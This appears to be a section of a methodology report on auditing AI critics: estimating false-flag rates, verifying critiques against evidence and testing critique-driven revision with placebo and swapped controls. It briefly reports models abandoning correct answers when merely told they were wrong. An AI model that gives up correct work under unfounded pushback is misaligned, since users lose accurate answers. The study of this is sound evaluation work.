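Nie and colleagues describe an error that a small counterexample exposes. A published benchmark contained a proof about a rectangle divided into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner. The proof claimed that each cut inside the large rectangle must run all the way across it, and expert annotators had marked every step correct. Cutting a square into top and bottom halves, then cutting only the bottom half vertically, refutes the claim, because the vertical cut stops in the middle of the square and no three pieces share a corner. A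 reader can confirm this with a sketch, without understanding the rest of the proof. Nie and colleagues relabeled this solution and four others as invalid, out of 42 that the benchmark had listed as valid.

In Marro and colleagues' protocol, the critic and the model that wrote the answer can debate the flag for up to five turns each. Other models then vote on it, and a person decides when those models disagree. The experiment covered 2,464 answers to mathematics questions and took about 90 hours of human work. When weaker models such as GPT-3.5 replaced the people, the ranking of the tested models hardly changed. This is good evidence that a weak checker can settle enough narrow disputes to rank models, but the ranking can stay stable even if the checker misjudges individual flags.

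### True flags that nobody can prove

A critic may notice a real fault without being able to produce a witness, such as a counterexample, that proves it. Some complaints, such as that an explanation will confuse beginners, have no witness. Others have one that is hard to find. For example, a mathematician may correctly suspect that a general claim is false long before anyone constructs a counterexample.

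In Marro and colleagues' protocol, such a flag usually has one of two outcomes. If the checker rejects it, the answer counts as correct. If the checker can't decide, the protocol leaves the answer out of the ranking. Both rules are defensible for ranking models, but neither outcome shows that the flag was false. An auditor who wants a false-flag rate should therefore keep separate counts of flags that evidence supports, flags that evidence refutes, and flags that nobody could settle.

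Marro and colleagues also found a way to detect some missed faults without an answer key. They took pairs of answers to the same question that no critic had proved wrong and asked GPT-5.4 whether both could be right. GPT-5.4 labeled 160 of 3,779 pairs (4.2%) as contradictory. If those labels are correct, at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong. The share of contradictory pairs was 14% to 18% when one answer came from GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% when both came from the strongest models.

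Marro and colleagues suggest that the protocol misses fewer errors as models improve. But the test can't detect a mistake that two models share, and the strongest models may share mistakes more often than weak ones. The 4.2% figure is therefore better read as a sign that some faults escaped than as a measure of how many.

### Refuting a criticism with a quotation

Evidence can also show that a flag is false. If a critic complains that a paper never explains how a parameter was chosen, a sentence in the paper that explains the choice refutes the complaint. In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) applied this test to human reviewers' comments on papers from NeurIPS 2021, a machine-learning conference. A language model could label a criticism refuted only if it quoted at least eight consecutive words from the paper as evidence.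 A program then searched the paper for the quotation and downgraded the verdict if it wasn't there.

The model could uphold a criticism only if the reviewer had said something was missing and the model had searched for it under at least three terms without finding it. It therefore could not uphold a correct complaint about a wrong number in a table or an invalid step in a proof. Such complaints ended up as "partial" or "unclear", along with many that may be false.

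The model upheld 34.1% of 5,527 concrete criticisms, refuted 18.2%, and couldn't settle the other 47.7%. If its verdicts are correct, between 18% and 66% of the criticisms were false, depending on how many of the unsettled ones were false.

Even the lower figure may be too high. Liu and colleagues had only the final versions of the papers, whose authors could have added missing material after reading the reviews. A reviewer who correctly noticed a missing citation would then appear wrong. About 89% of all the refuted criticisms were claims that something was missing, so this could have affected most of them.

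The quotation rule prevents a model from refuting a flag with an invented passage, but it doesn't ensure that a real passage answers the complaint. To test this, Liu and colleagues turned each of 25 sentences into a complaint that the paper omitted what the sentence said, then had the model check the complaint against that paper and an unrelated one. The model gave the right verdict in 48 of 50 cases. These complaints were probably easier than real ones, because a single sentence settled each of them.

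The same data show why agreement is a poor substitute for evidence. Two separate committees had reviewed each paper. Criticisms that both committees raised were no more likely to be upheld, and no less likely to be refuted, than criticisms that only one raised. An issue was much more likely to reach the final decision note if several reviewers had raised it, but whether it was correct made no difference. Repeated reviews by one model are likely to be even less independent than reviews by these people, who at least had different training and interests.

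### Deciding what experts should read

When neither a second model nor a witness can establish whether a flag is correct, an expert has to decide. Nie and colleagues study how to use experts' time when models produce far more solutions than anyone can read and few are valid. In their approach, which they call one-sided verification, a system rejects as many invalid solutions as it can while limiting the share of valid ones it rejects, for example to 5%. Experts then read only the rest.

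The system separates finding an error from confirming it. A proposer examines the whole solution and progressively smaller parts of it, and lists everything that might be wrong. A validator then takes the proposed errors one at a time, with the full solution in view, and classifies each as not real, minor or substantial. It votes 16 times on each error, and the system rejects the solution if any error gets enough votes for "substantial". The system can tolerate false flags from the proposer because no flag counts until the validator confirms it.

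Confirming a specific error seems to be easier than judging a whole solution. On research-level problems, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had an AUROC of 0.68 when it judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged proposed errors. The comparison is slightly unfair, because people labelled the solutions, while another model, GPT-6 Astra, decided which proposed errors were real and substantial. Part of the higher score may reflect standards that the two OpenAI models share.

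The results for whole solutions don't have this problem. With false rejections limited to 5%, taking 16 votes on each whole solution rejected 38.4% of invalid solutions to Putnam problems. Separating the two steps raised this to 70.4%, and raised the rate on the research-level problems from 35.9% to 58.0%. On average across three benchmarks, experts would have had 46% fewer invalid solutions to read, or 57% fewer after the validator was trained further.

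The saving depends on how rare valid solutions are. If $v$ is the share of solutions that are valid, $T$ the share of invalid solutions that the system rejects, and $F$ the share of valid ones that it rejects, the number of solutions an expert reads for each valid one found is

$$1+\frac{(1-v)(1-T)}{v(1-F)}$$

If one solution in ten is valid and the system wrongly rejects 5% of the valid ones, the Putnam figures imply that an expert reads about 6.8 solutions for each valid one with simple voting, and 3.8 when proposing and validating are separate steps.

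The 5% limit is hard to guarantee. In the main experiments, Nie and colleagues chose the rejection threshold using the same solutions on which they measured the result. In a more realistic test, they set the threshold using 100 other Putnam solutions known to be valid. The system then rejected 45 of 58 invalid solutions and two of 50 valid ones. The false-rejection rate was 4%, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from 1% to 13%. The method still needs a partial answer key, because somebody must first confirm the solutions used to set the threshold.

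Nie and colleagues also applied the system, with stronger models, to 11 OpenAI preprints, each presenting a solution to a central mathematical problem. It found mistakes in all 11, and experts confirmed them, though the main results still held after corrections. This is impressive evidence that the system finds real faults, but Nie and colleagues don't say how many other flags the experts dismissed, so the case study gives no false-flag rate.

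Experts also never read the solutions that the system rejects, so if the validator wrongly confirms a flag on a valid solution, nobody learns of the mistake. Estimating how often this happens requires experts to review a sample of the rejected solutions as well.

### Checking 200 flags out of 10,000

Suppose a critic has raised 10,000 flags and experts have time to check 200. The auditor chooses the 200 at random, and the experts find that 30 are false. The estimated false-flag rate is 30/200, or 15%, with a 95% Wilson interval of roughly 11% to 21%. The full set therefore probably contains between 1,100 and 2,100 false flags. Although the experts checked only 2% of the flags, the estimate is precise enough to reject a claim that 95% of the critic's flags are correct.

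The width of the interval depends mainly on the number of flags checked, and hardly at all on the total. Checking 200 out of a million would give nearly the same interval. Halving the width requires checking about four times as many flags. If experts checked 800 flags and found 120 false, the interval would be about 13% to 18%.

Random selection is essential because auditing only flags that users complained about would make the critic look worse than it is, and auditing only flags that developers accepted would make it look better. The calculation also treats the flags as independent. If 50 of the 200 come from one long document, a single misunderstanding could account for many of the false ones, and the true uncertainty would be larger than the calculated one. It is safer to choose answers at random and estimate the uncertainty from the variation between them.

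Experts won't be able to settle every flag. Suppose they review 200 flags and find 30 false and 150 true, but can't decide on the remaining 20. Counting those 20 as true gives a false-flag rate of 15%, and counting them as false gives 25%. An honest report would give both figures, because sampling more flags can't remove this uncertainty.

The 15% also applies to all the flags together. Almost all of a critic's flags about wrong numbers may be correct, while half of its flags about missing explanations are mistaken. A team that wants a rate for each type has to sample enough flags of each.

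### How the standard of proof changes the count

AI medical scribes listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave 142 consultations to three commercial scribes and audited the 565 notes they produced. A model searched the notes and flagged thousands of possible errors. Two models from different companies then checked each important flag against the transcript, with instructions to refute it if they could defensibly do so. A third model decided when they disagreed.

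One category covered fabrications, where the note contains something that the consultation doesn't support. In one case, the patient's name was inaudible and the scribe called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug. The panel verified 97 of 395 candidate fabrications, or 24.6%. The rest of the audit suggests that not all of the other 298 flags were false.

Fox and colleagues had one of the models re-review 1,295 candidate flags of all kinds under a more lenient instruction, which was to keep a flag if a reasonable reviewer would want the note corrected, even if the point was minor or arguable. The model had verified 9.3% of these flags under the strict instruction, and it verified 79.0% under the lenient one. The notes and transcripts were the same, and every flag that passed the strict review also passed the lenient one. An auditor who counted every unverified flag as false would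 therefore report a false-flag rate of 91% or 21%, depending on the instruction.

The choice of reviewer also mattered, but less. Given the same strict instruction, the other company's model verified 17.8%. Adding it and the tiebreaker to the harsher model raised the share verified by only one percentage point. A second reviewer can be a weaker safeguard than it appears when the wording of the instruction has already determined most of the result.

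The wording had the largest effect on flags that called for judgment. Of the flags about text under the wrong heading, the panel verified about 4% and the lenient reviewer 88.5%. A reviewer can nearly always defend the placement of a sentence, but may still want to move it. Across all the flags it considered, the panel verified 32.2% of those about a wrong dose or measurement and 6.1% of those about omissions. The flags about omissions weren't necessarily worse, because a transcript can show what a dose was but not whether a note had to mention a symptom.

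To find out why the panel refused flags, Fox and colleagues had a model classify 40 refused flags about omissions. By its classification, 26 concerned facts that were immaterial or not required in that kind of note, ten concerned facts that appeared elsewhere in the note, and one concerned a fact that was never in the consultation. The model classified the other three as wrongly refused. The sample is small, and the classifying model had served on the panel, but the panel seems to have refused most of these flags because the omitted facts were unimportant, not because the flags were false.

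Two clinicians also judged samples of flags without knowing which ones the panel had verified. A physician co-author upheld 20 of 21 verified flags, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. They also considered all 13 refused flags in their samples genuine. This shows that a refused flag can describe a real fault, but the 13 don't represent refused flags in general, because Fox and colleagues chose them from flags that the panel had itself rated important.

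The clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 flags they saw. As Fox and colleagues acknowledge, this could mean that nearly all the flags were real or that clinicians tend to accept whatever flag they are asked to check. An auditor could distinguish these explanations by mixing in some flags known to be false, much as planted errors test a critic. If the experts accept those too, their approval is little evidence that the other flags are real.

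If a team plans to revise answers based on a critic's flags, the experts should record separately whether each fault exists and whether it is worth correcting, as Nie and colleagues' validator does. Acting on a trivial but true flag wastes effort, while acting on a false one can introduce an error. A single verdict of "verified" would overstate the risk from a critic that flags trivial faults and understate the risk from one that invents serious ones.

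### Claims that the experts never mentioned

In *SAGE*, Varapaev, Chetvergov and colleagues (2026) used experts' written comments to audit a system that drafts reviews of grant applications. The system checks an application against up to 228 specific points, such as whether the budget matches the planned activities, and combines the results into comments and scores. Reviewers at a foundation read its drafts for 35 applications and then wrote their own assessments. A language model extracted 1,584 claims from the drafts and compared each with the corresponding expert's comment.

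The experts' comments confirmed 51.2% of the claims, disputed 18.6% and didn't address the other 30.2%. Some of the claims were praise rather than flags, but unaddressed claims cause the same problem with any critic. The share of false claims was 18.6% if every unaddressed claim was right, and 48.8% if they were all wrong. Leaving them out gives 26.7%, but that assumes the experts were as likely to comment on a false claim as on a true one. They may have passed over claims that were obviously right, or ignored false ones that didn't affect the score.

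The 51.2% for SAGE doesn't show that its claims were more accurate than the candidate fabrications in the medical notes, 24.6% of which survived, because a reviewer writing a general comment applies a much looser test than a panel instructed to refute each flag. The experts had also read SAGE's drafts before they wrote, and may have repeated claims without checking them. SAGE's scores agreed more closely with those of the reviewers who had seen its drafts (a kappa of 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) than with those of the original reviewers, who hadn't (0.29). The drafts may have influenced the later reviewers, but the difference could also come from how scores were calculated, which changed between the two rounds.

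Varapaev and colleagues read the comments the language model had marked as disputed and found recurring problems, including wrong calculations, evidence used for the wrong criterion, and conclusions about documents the system had never received. A program could recalculate a budget, and a reviewer could quickly look for a missing document. Asking experts to mark each sampled claim as true, false or undecidable would take longer than reading their general comments, but it would reduce the 30.2% for which the audit has no evidence.

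## Judging a critique by the revision it produces

Asking experts to judge flags one at a time is slow, and they can't settle every flag. It takes less work to give the critique to a reviser and score the revised answer. This is called closed-loop evaluation, after control systems that feed their output back in as input. It requires a way to score answers, such as an answer key, but nobody has to read the flags.

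The score measures whether a critique was useful, not whether it was true. In the file example, a reviser who reads the false flag about the two dots might reread the function, notice the weak `startswith` comparison and repair it. The false flag would then get credit for a repair that wasn't in it. A true flag gets no credit if the reviser can't act on it.

### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

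Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) based their *RealCritic* benchmark on closed-loop evaluation because they distrusted the common practice of counting a critique as good whenever its verdict is correct. To test that practice, they had Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model from 2024, critique 100 attempted solutions to maths problems, and had graduate students assess the critiques. The model's verdict was correct in 81.3% of cases, but about a third of the critiques with correct verdicts were poor. Some rejected a wrong solution without finding its real error, and others approved a right solution while complaining about one of its steps.

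The students also rated 14.6% of all critiques as good even though the verdict was wrong. When a verdict was wrong, they only had to decide whether the reasoning contradicted it, so a critique that approved a faulty solution passed if its reasoning was consistent with that approval. The true share of poor critiques is therefore probably higher than the reported 30.1%.

In the benchmark, a model reads a question and a proposed solution, checks the steps until it finds an error, gives a verdict and writes a corrected solution. The benchmark scores only the final answer of the corrected solution. The 2,093 questions range from school maths to graduate-level science, and about half of the supplied solutions are correct. The models also critiqued and corrected their own solutions to the same questions.

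| Model (all from 2024) | Solves the question alone | Corrects its own solution | Corrects another model's solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.0% | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| Mistral Large | 58.9% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | 67.6% | 62.5% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 64.0% | 61.0% | 57.2% |
| GPT-4o | 58.6% | 54.1% | 55.1% |
| o1-mini | 59.3% | 62.6% | 65.6% |

A model that copied every supplied solution would score about 50%, so Tang and colleagues report how far each model exceeds 50%. By that measure, GPT-4o gained 5.1 points from critiquing other models' solutions. But GPT-4o and three other models would have scored higher by ignoring those solutions and answering the questions themselves. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, GPT-4o scored 84.6% when critiquing solutions, well above the 50% baseline, but 94.9% when solving the problems alone.

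When the same model writes both the critique and the revision, a good solver can write a worthless critique and then solve the problem from scratch. Tang and colleagues anticipated this and had another model look for responses that solved the problem before critiquing it or failed to address errors identified in their own critiques. In a manual check of 100 responses, 98% followed the required procedure. But a model can follow the procedure without basing its correction on its critique.

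o1-mini, an early reasoning model, was the only one that improved its own solutions, by 3.3 points on average. Its first answers were oddly poor on two of the eight sets of questions. It scored 20.1% on college maths, where the other models scored 40% to 46%, and 68.1% on school science, where they scored 87% to 94%. Correction brought it roughly level with them, so the scoring program may simply have failed to read many of its first answers. On the other six sets, o1-mini lost 2.9 points on average by correcting itself.

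Tang and colleagues also asked for repeated rounds of critique, and three of the models got steadily worse. In each new round, they first asked the model whether it was sure its critique was correct. Chang and Geng's tests showed that this question alone can make a model abandon a right answer.

### A weak critic and a stronger reviser

It is easier to see what a critique contributes when one model writes it and another makes the revision. Jin and colleagues used this setup in June 2026 to test weak-critic strong oversight, their idea that a weak critic can help a stronger model by pointing it in a useful direction. They trained neither model during this experiment.

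Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, wrote and revised the answers, and Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion, critiqued them. They worked on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. In a second test, Qwen3-1.7B critiqued the work of Qwen3-8B on 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Both Qwen models reasoned at length before answering. In one attempt at each problem, the critic solved 40.0% and Qwen3-8B solved 71.7%.

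For a question $x$, the strong model $S$ writes an answer, the weak model $W$ critiques it, and the strong model revises the answer after reading the critique:

$$a_i=S(x),\qquad c_i=W(x,a_i),\qquad r_i=S(x,a_i,c_i)$$

Jin and colleagues call this sequence a chain and ran up to 16 independent chains per question. They report pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of the first $k$ final answers is right. For comparison, the strong model also answered each question $k$ times without critique or revision.

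To test whether critique quality matters, they picked one critique from the first $k$ chains on a question and gave it to the reviser with each of the $k$ first answers. The "best" critique came from a chain in which a wrong answer had become right, the "worst" from a chain in which a right answer had become wrong, and the "random" one from any chain. Selecting the best and worst critiques requires the answer key.

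| Phi-4's score (%) | GPQA pass@1 | GPQA pass@2 | GPQA pass@4 | GPQA pass@16 | IFEval pass@1 | IFEval pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critique, no revision | 50.51 | 62.12 | 74.75 | 83.84 | 61.61 | 77.82 |
| Each answer's own weak critique | 51.99 | 66.67 | 77.27 | 90.40 | 72.11 | 90.76 |
| Best critique | 51.52 | 66.16 | 80.30 | 92.42 | 73.81 | 90.94 |
| Random critique | 51.99 | 61.62 | 72.22 | 87.37 | 71.29 | 88.54 |
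| Worst critique | 51.52 | 61.11 | 68.18 | 83.33 | 68.29 | 87.99 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that weak critiques help, that their quality matters, and that a good critique can improve answers it wasn't written for. The gap between the best and worst critiques supports the second conclusion, but part of that gap comes from how the critiques were selected. The best critique was selected after it had led to a right answer to the same question, and the worst after it had turned a right answer into a wrong one.

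The pass@1 scores are also hard to explain. With a single chain there is only one critique to choose from, so the last four rows should describe the same procedure, yet their IFEval scores range from 68.29% to 73.81%. Either this 5.5-point spread came from chance in rewriting the answers, or the critiques came from a wider pool than the description suggests. In either case, gaps of a point or two between the rows mean little.

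### What pass@16 hides

Pass@k can be high even when revision spoils many more answers than it corrects. Suppose a model answers two questions 16 times each, and its first answers are all right on one question and all wrong on the other. Revision then spoils 15 of the right answers and corrects one of the wrong ones. The number of right answers falls from 16 to two, but pass@16 rises from 50% to 100% because each question now has at least one right answer.

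Pass@k also rewards variety. Each GPQA question has four options, so the chance that random guessing finds the right one at least once in 16 attempts is

$$1-0.75^{16}\approx 0.99$$

Guessing would therefore beat every pass@16 score for GPQA in the table. A critique could raise pass@16 just by making the reviser's choices vary more, without improving the reviser's judgment. In the best, random and worst conditions, all the answers to a question received the same critique, which may have made the revisions more alike. That would lower pass@16 even if the critique were no worse than the others.

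Pass@k makes sense when someone can pick out the right answer afterwards, for instance by testing 16 programs. Users of an unchecked critic usually can't do that, so pass@1 is closer to what they would experience. At pass@1, weak critiques added about three correct answers out of 198 on GPQA and two out of 60 on the AIME. The 10.5-point gain on IFEval is much stronger evidence that the whole procedure helps, though it doesn't show that the critiques are responsible.

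### Comparing equal numbers of generations

At the same value of $k$, critique and revision use twice as many strong-model generations as plain sampling, because each chain includes a first answer and a revision. With 16 generations, Phi-4 could write 16 separate answers, or eight answers and eight revisions. It is therefore fairer to compare Jin and colleagues' scores at the same number of generations.

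| Strong-model generations | GPQA: sampling | GPQA: critique | IFEval: sampling | IFEval: critique | AIME: sampling | AIME: critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.12 | 51.99 | 67.99 | 72.11 | 81.67 | 75.00 |
| 4 | 74.75 | 66.67 | 72.33 | 79.71 | 81.67 | 81.67 |
| 8 | 81.31 | 77.27 | 75.53 | 84.64 | 83.33 | 81.67 |
| 16 | 83.84 | 86.36 | 77.82 | 88.05 | 86.67 | 85.00 |

On GPQA, plain sampling is ahead until 16 generations, when critique and revision lead by 2.5 points. On the AIME, critique and revision never do better than sampling. They are ahead throughout only on IFEval. The comparison is still slightly biased in the critic's favour, because it leaves out the compute needed to run the weak model and to process the reviser's longer prompts.

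When a system has to give one answer, pass@1 is the relevant score. Extra samples are then useless without a way to choose among them, whereas a revision at least replaces the first answer. This is a fair reason to prefer a critic to drawing 16 samples, but on GPQA the gain at pass@1 was only 1.5 points.

### How much does a second attempt help?

On GPQA, the worst critiques did worse than plain sampling from pass@2 onward. The difference was largest at pass@4, at 13 questions, and shrank to one question by pass@16. On IFEval, the worst critiques beat plain sampling at every value of $k$. At pass@16, weak critiques raised the score by 12.9 points and the worst ones by 10.2.

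One likely explanation is that asking for a revision helps by itself. IFEval's instructions include requirements such as a minimum word count, which a model can check on a second reading without a critique. The "worst" critiques may also have been better than their label suggests. A right answer can become wrong by chance after a sound critique, and for some questions no chain ever made a right answer wrong, so the "worst" critique for those questions can't have done so either.

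Jin and colleagues' experiment can't separate these explanations, because Phi-4 never revised an answer without a critique. When they write that misleading critiques can be worse than no critique, they are comparing the revised answer with the unrevised first answer. Their results therefore support the claim that critique and revision together can help a stronger model, but not the narrower claim that the help came from the critic's advice.

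Other experiments show that the effect of a second attempt varies widely. In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) had models write eight solutions to each maths problem and put each through four rounds of rewriting, critique and correction. A majority vote then decided the answer. They repeated this without the critiques. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 29.4% with a vote over eight unrevised solutions, 55.6% with revision but no critiques, and 58.0% with critiques. The critiques therefore accounted for less than a tenth of the improvement. For the stronger Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the figures were 79.0%, 80.4% and 81.6%, so the critiques accounted for nearly half of a much smaller gain.

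On other tasks, a second attempt barely improves the answer. In *RefineBench* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro had four chances to improve its answers without being told what was wrong, and its score rose from 29.5% to 31.3%. When the prompt included the grading criteria, one revision raised the score to 70.7%.

Sometimes revision alone improves the work and feedback makes it worse. In *Feedback as an Interface*, a study of machine translation, Liu, Tomori and colleagues (2026) found that models improved their translations by 0.39 points on an automatic quality scale when they revised them without feedback. When the models received comments from another model or from themselves, average quality fell from 83.46 to 82.13. The two tests used different sets of sentences, and no person judged the translations. But if both results hold, comparing the revised translations only with the originals understates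 the harm the comments did.

### The arms a sound test needs

To show that a critique improved the answers, a test must vary only the feedback. Every condition must start from the same first answers and use the same reviser, prompt and settings.

| Arm | What the reviser receives | What the arm reveals |
|---|---|---|
| No revision | Nothing, because the first answer stands | The starting score |
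| Revision without a critique | The question, the answer and a request to improve it | The effect of a second attempt |
| Placebo critique | The same, plus text in the form of a critique with no relevant content | The effect of receiving criticism of any kind |
| Swapped critique | The same, plus a genuine critique of a different answer | The effect of specific, expert-sounding advice that doesn't fit |
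| Real critique | The same, plus the critique of this answer | The effect of advice that fits |

If revisions made with the real critique beat only the unrevised answer, the improvement may come from having a second attempt. If they also beat revisions made with the placebo and the swapped critique, the reviser must have used something in the real critique that was specific to the answer. Harm and recovery rates should also be reported for every arm.

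The placebo should match the real critique in length, tone and, above all, verdict. In Chang and Geng's tests, telling a model that it had been wrong made it abandon about 30% of its right answers. If the real critiques call the answer incorrect and the placebos don't, the comparison measures the effect of that verdict as well as the critique's content. Length matters too. When Liu, Tomori and colleagues wrote short and long versions of the same comments, translations revised with the short version scored 83.30, compared with 80.67 for the long one.

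There are two ways to swap critiques, and they test different things. A critique of an answer to another question is irrelevant in nearly every detail, while a critique of another answer to the same question may still contain a useful hint, such as a formula that applies to any attempt. Jin and colleagues' random condition mostly used the second kind, and it scored 3.5 points higher than plain sampling on GPQA at pass@16.

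A control that takes less compute is to test critiques only on questions that the model keeps getting wrong. *Critique-GRPO* (2025), on training models with critiques, does this with questions that a model failed in all four attempts, so that a right revision is less likely to be a lucky retry. Luck is still possible, since a model with a 10% chance of solving a problem fails four times in a row about 66% of the time. The method also leaves out every right answer, so it can't show how many of them the model would change to wrong ones after a critique.

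### A test with all five arms

In August 2026, *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues) compared all five arms on creative and professional writing. The reviser was Qwen3-8B, and an automatic evaluator scored the texts out of 100. The critic was another copy of Qwen3-8B that the researchers had trained to write useful critiques.

The first drafts scored 72.33 on average. Revising them without a critique raised the average by 0.97 points. A placebo critique, which always made the same general request for more clarity, relevance and quality, raised it by 1.01, so generic criticism added almost nothing to the effect of a second attempt. Critiques written for other texts raised it by only 0.55, which suggests that advice that didn't fit the draft distracted the reviser. The critiques the critic wrote for each draft raised it by 2.78.

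The real critiques therefore produced a gain about 1.8 points larger than the best control did. Without the controls, the critic would have received credit for the full 2.78 points, even though the reviser could have achieved more than a third of that gain with the placebo. The controls are even more important for an ordinary critic. When OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B wrote the critiques without special training, the gain was 1.49 points, only half a point more than with the placebo. Kim and colleagues report no margin of error for these gains, so it isn't clear that an untrained critic helped at all.

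### A placebo that beat the real feedback

*Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, July 2026) applied the same reasoning to code repair. İşcan preregistered the study, fixing the comparisons and pass marks before seeing the results. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a very small code model, attempted 40 programming tasks that it had found hard, with four attempts per task in each arm.

In the real arm, the prompt included information about errors found by running the model's failed programs. The placebo kept the task, layout and headings but replaced the error information with irrelevant text. A third arm received plausible error information from a different task, and a baseline left out the intervention. A task counted as solved if at least one of the four programs passed its public tests, which the model's developers or users can see.

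The model solved 12 tasks with the placebo, 10 with the real error information, eight with the mismatched information and seven in the baseline arm. İşcan had decided to credit the content only if the real information led to at least three more solved tasks than the baseline and at least five more than either the placebo or the mismatched information. It beat the baseline by exactly three but missed the other two thresholds. A study that compared it only with the baseline could have reported a success.

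In an earlier pilot from the same research programme, self-repair solved six more of 69 tasks than fresh attempts did, but only one more than a placebo did.

İşcan also trained small add-ons to the model's weights on 1,964 examples, each pairing a task and a failed program with the program's errors. The model solved eight tasks both with and without this training. It solved ten after training on examples with errors from the wrong tasks.

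These results don't show that real and fake error information are equally useful, and İşcan explicitly declines to claim that they are. In the comparisons between prompts, the two arms had different outcomes on only six to eight tasks, so the real arm would have had to win all of them to meet the study's strictest significance threshold. İşcan also never ran the hidden tests that would have shown whether the tasks counted as solved really were.

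The study is also only indirect evidence about critics, because the error information came from running the code. If anything, this makes the result more surprising, since that feedback was more reliable than most critics' flags. But a model with 1.5 billion parameters may be unable to use even good feedback, and a larger one might have benefited from it.

A separate pilot revealed that the placebo prompt left out the programming task along with the error information. Any real feedback would have beaten it, because the model had no description of the program to write. İşcan restored the task before the main experiment. A placebo that removes too much makes a critic look good for the wrong reason, so the two prompts need a line-by-line comparison before a test begins.

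### The same critique with different revisers

Kim and colleagues argue that a critique has no fixed value, because the result depends on which model revises the work. They call the revising model the actor, and a critic trained for a particular actor an actor-conditioned critic. They tested this claim on 1,000 writing tasks, changing one model at a time.

The first comparison kept the draft and the reviser, Qwen3-8B, the same and replaced an 8-billion-parameter critic with one four times as large. A judge model that saw the task, the draft and the critique, but not the revision, rated the larger critic's critiques 0.13 points higher on a 10-point scale. But the reviser followed them less closely, by 0.22 points, and the texts improved by only 0.09 more than with the smaller critic. The second comparison kept the draft and the critique the same and used a larger reviser. It followed the critique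 more closely, by 1.00 points, and the improvement grew by 0.31.

An example from Kim and colleagues shows how a critique can be too ambitious. The task was to write a martial-arts story in which calligraphy shapes the plot. The smaller critic proposed a former rival and a stronger role for the mentor, and the reviser added both. The larger critic proposed a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, the characters' motives, the climax, the ending and the dialogue. The judge preferred this critique, but the reviser adopted only scattered pieces of it. Kim and colleagues chose the example to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how common it is.

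In comparing revisers, Kim and colleagues didn't measure how much each one would improve a draft without a critique, and a larger model would probably improve it more. The larger model followed the advice more closely, which suggests that it did use the advice better, but some of the 0.31 may come simply from a better writer redoing the draft.

Stronger evidence comes from an experiment with perfect feedback. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 19 models could meet requirements that a program can check, such as an exact word count. After each attempt, the program reported every remaining violation, including how many words to add or remove, and the model could revise up to eight times. Average success across three kinds of task ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3-1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

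Some of that range could reflect the quality of the first drafts, so Jiang and colleagues also gave different revisers the same drafts for the word-count tasks. When the drafts came from GLM-4 9B, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 85.4% of cases, while GLM-4 9B, revising its own drafts, succeeded in 8.3%. The two models are about the same size, so size doesn't explain the difference. In a closed-loop test, the same flawless critic would score 85% or 8%, depending on the reviser.

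The experiment also shows how revisers fail. Jiang and colleagues held the drafts fixed, varied the change in word count requested in the feedback, and measured the actual change. Some models made the right kind of change but too little of it, and others handled additions and deletions differently. Qwen3-30B-A3B typically left the length unchanged when the request was between removing 10 words and adding 20. A critic would look useless with that reviser even if all its flags were true.

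One remedy is to train the critic for the reviser it will work with. In Kim and colleagues' method, the critic writes four critiques of a draft and the reviser acts on each one separately. Then gpt-oss-120B reads the task, draft, critique and revision, and gives a score from 1 to 10. The score depends on whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the reviser followed it, and whether the criticised part improved. An improvement unrelated to the critique should therefore earn little, whereas scoring only the revised answer would reward it.

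Critiques from the critic trained this way produced the 2.78-point gain. The gain was 2.11 points when Kim and colleagues rewarded a critic only for better final texts, and 1.90 when they rewarded one only for critiques that looked good. The match between critic and reviser also mattered when Qwen3-8B learned from the revised texts. Its own writing improved by 3.63 points with a critic trained for Qwen3-8B, but by 2.29 with one trained for the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

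These gains still depend on a model's judgment of what counts as a real weakness. As a check, Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 score 800 of the revisions. When both judges had a preference between two revisions of the same draft, they chose the same one 77.9% of the time. But two judges can make the same mistake, just as a critic and its meta-verifier can, and the critic may then receive a high reward for a false flag.

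## Comparing unchecked critics with verified feedback

Comparing a critic's comments with a placebo or a swapped critique can show whether the comments contain anything useful, but not how much checking them first would have improved the revisions. Measuring that requires another set of revisions, made with verified feedback and everything else kept the same.

### What has to stay the same

In the file example, a test can confirm the flag about `startswith` and refute the one about the two dots. An experiment could give one reviser both flags and another only the confirmed one. Everything else must be the same for both revisers, including the style of the comments and the number of attempts.

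Comparing a terse compiler message with a chatty critique would measure the effect of tone as well as accuracy. The number of attempts also matters, because a system with a checker that recognises right answers can usually keep trying until one passes. If the verified system gets 15 attempts and the unchecked one gets a single revision, the extra attempts may explain most of the difference in their results.

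A checker in such a system can do up to three jobs: select the answers that need revision, inform the reviser about the fault, and stop the loop when an answer is right. An experiment that introduces all three at once can't show which one helped.

"Verified feedback" also covers very different amounts of information.

| What the checker has confirmed | What the reviser of the file function might read |
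|---|---|
| Nothing | Both of the critic's flags |
| The verdict | "The function is wrong." |
| The verdict and the place | "The function is wrong. The fault is in the `startswith` comparison." |
| The verdict, the place and the direction | The same, plus "Resolve symbolic links, then compare directories instead of text." |

Systems often mix verified feedback with unchecked critique. For example, a failing test proves that a function is wrong, and a critic then explains why. Nothing has checked the explanation, but a reviser that reads it in the same message as the test result may treat them as equally reliable.

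### GPT-4 as its own checker

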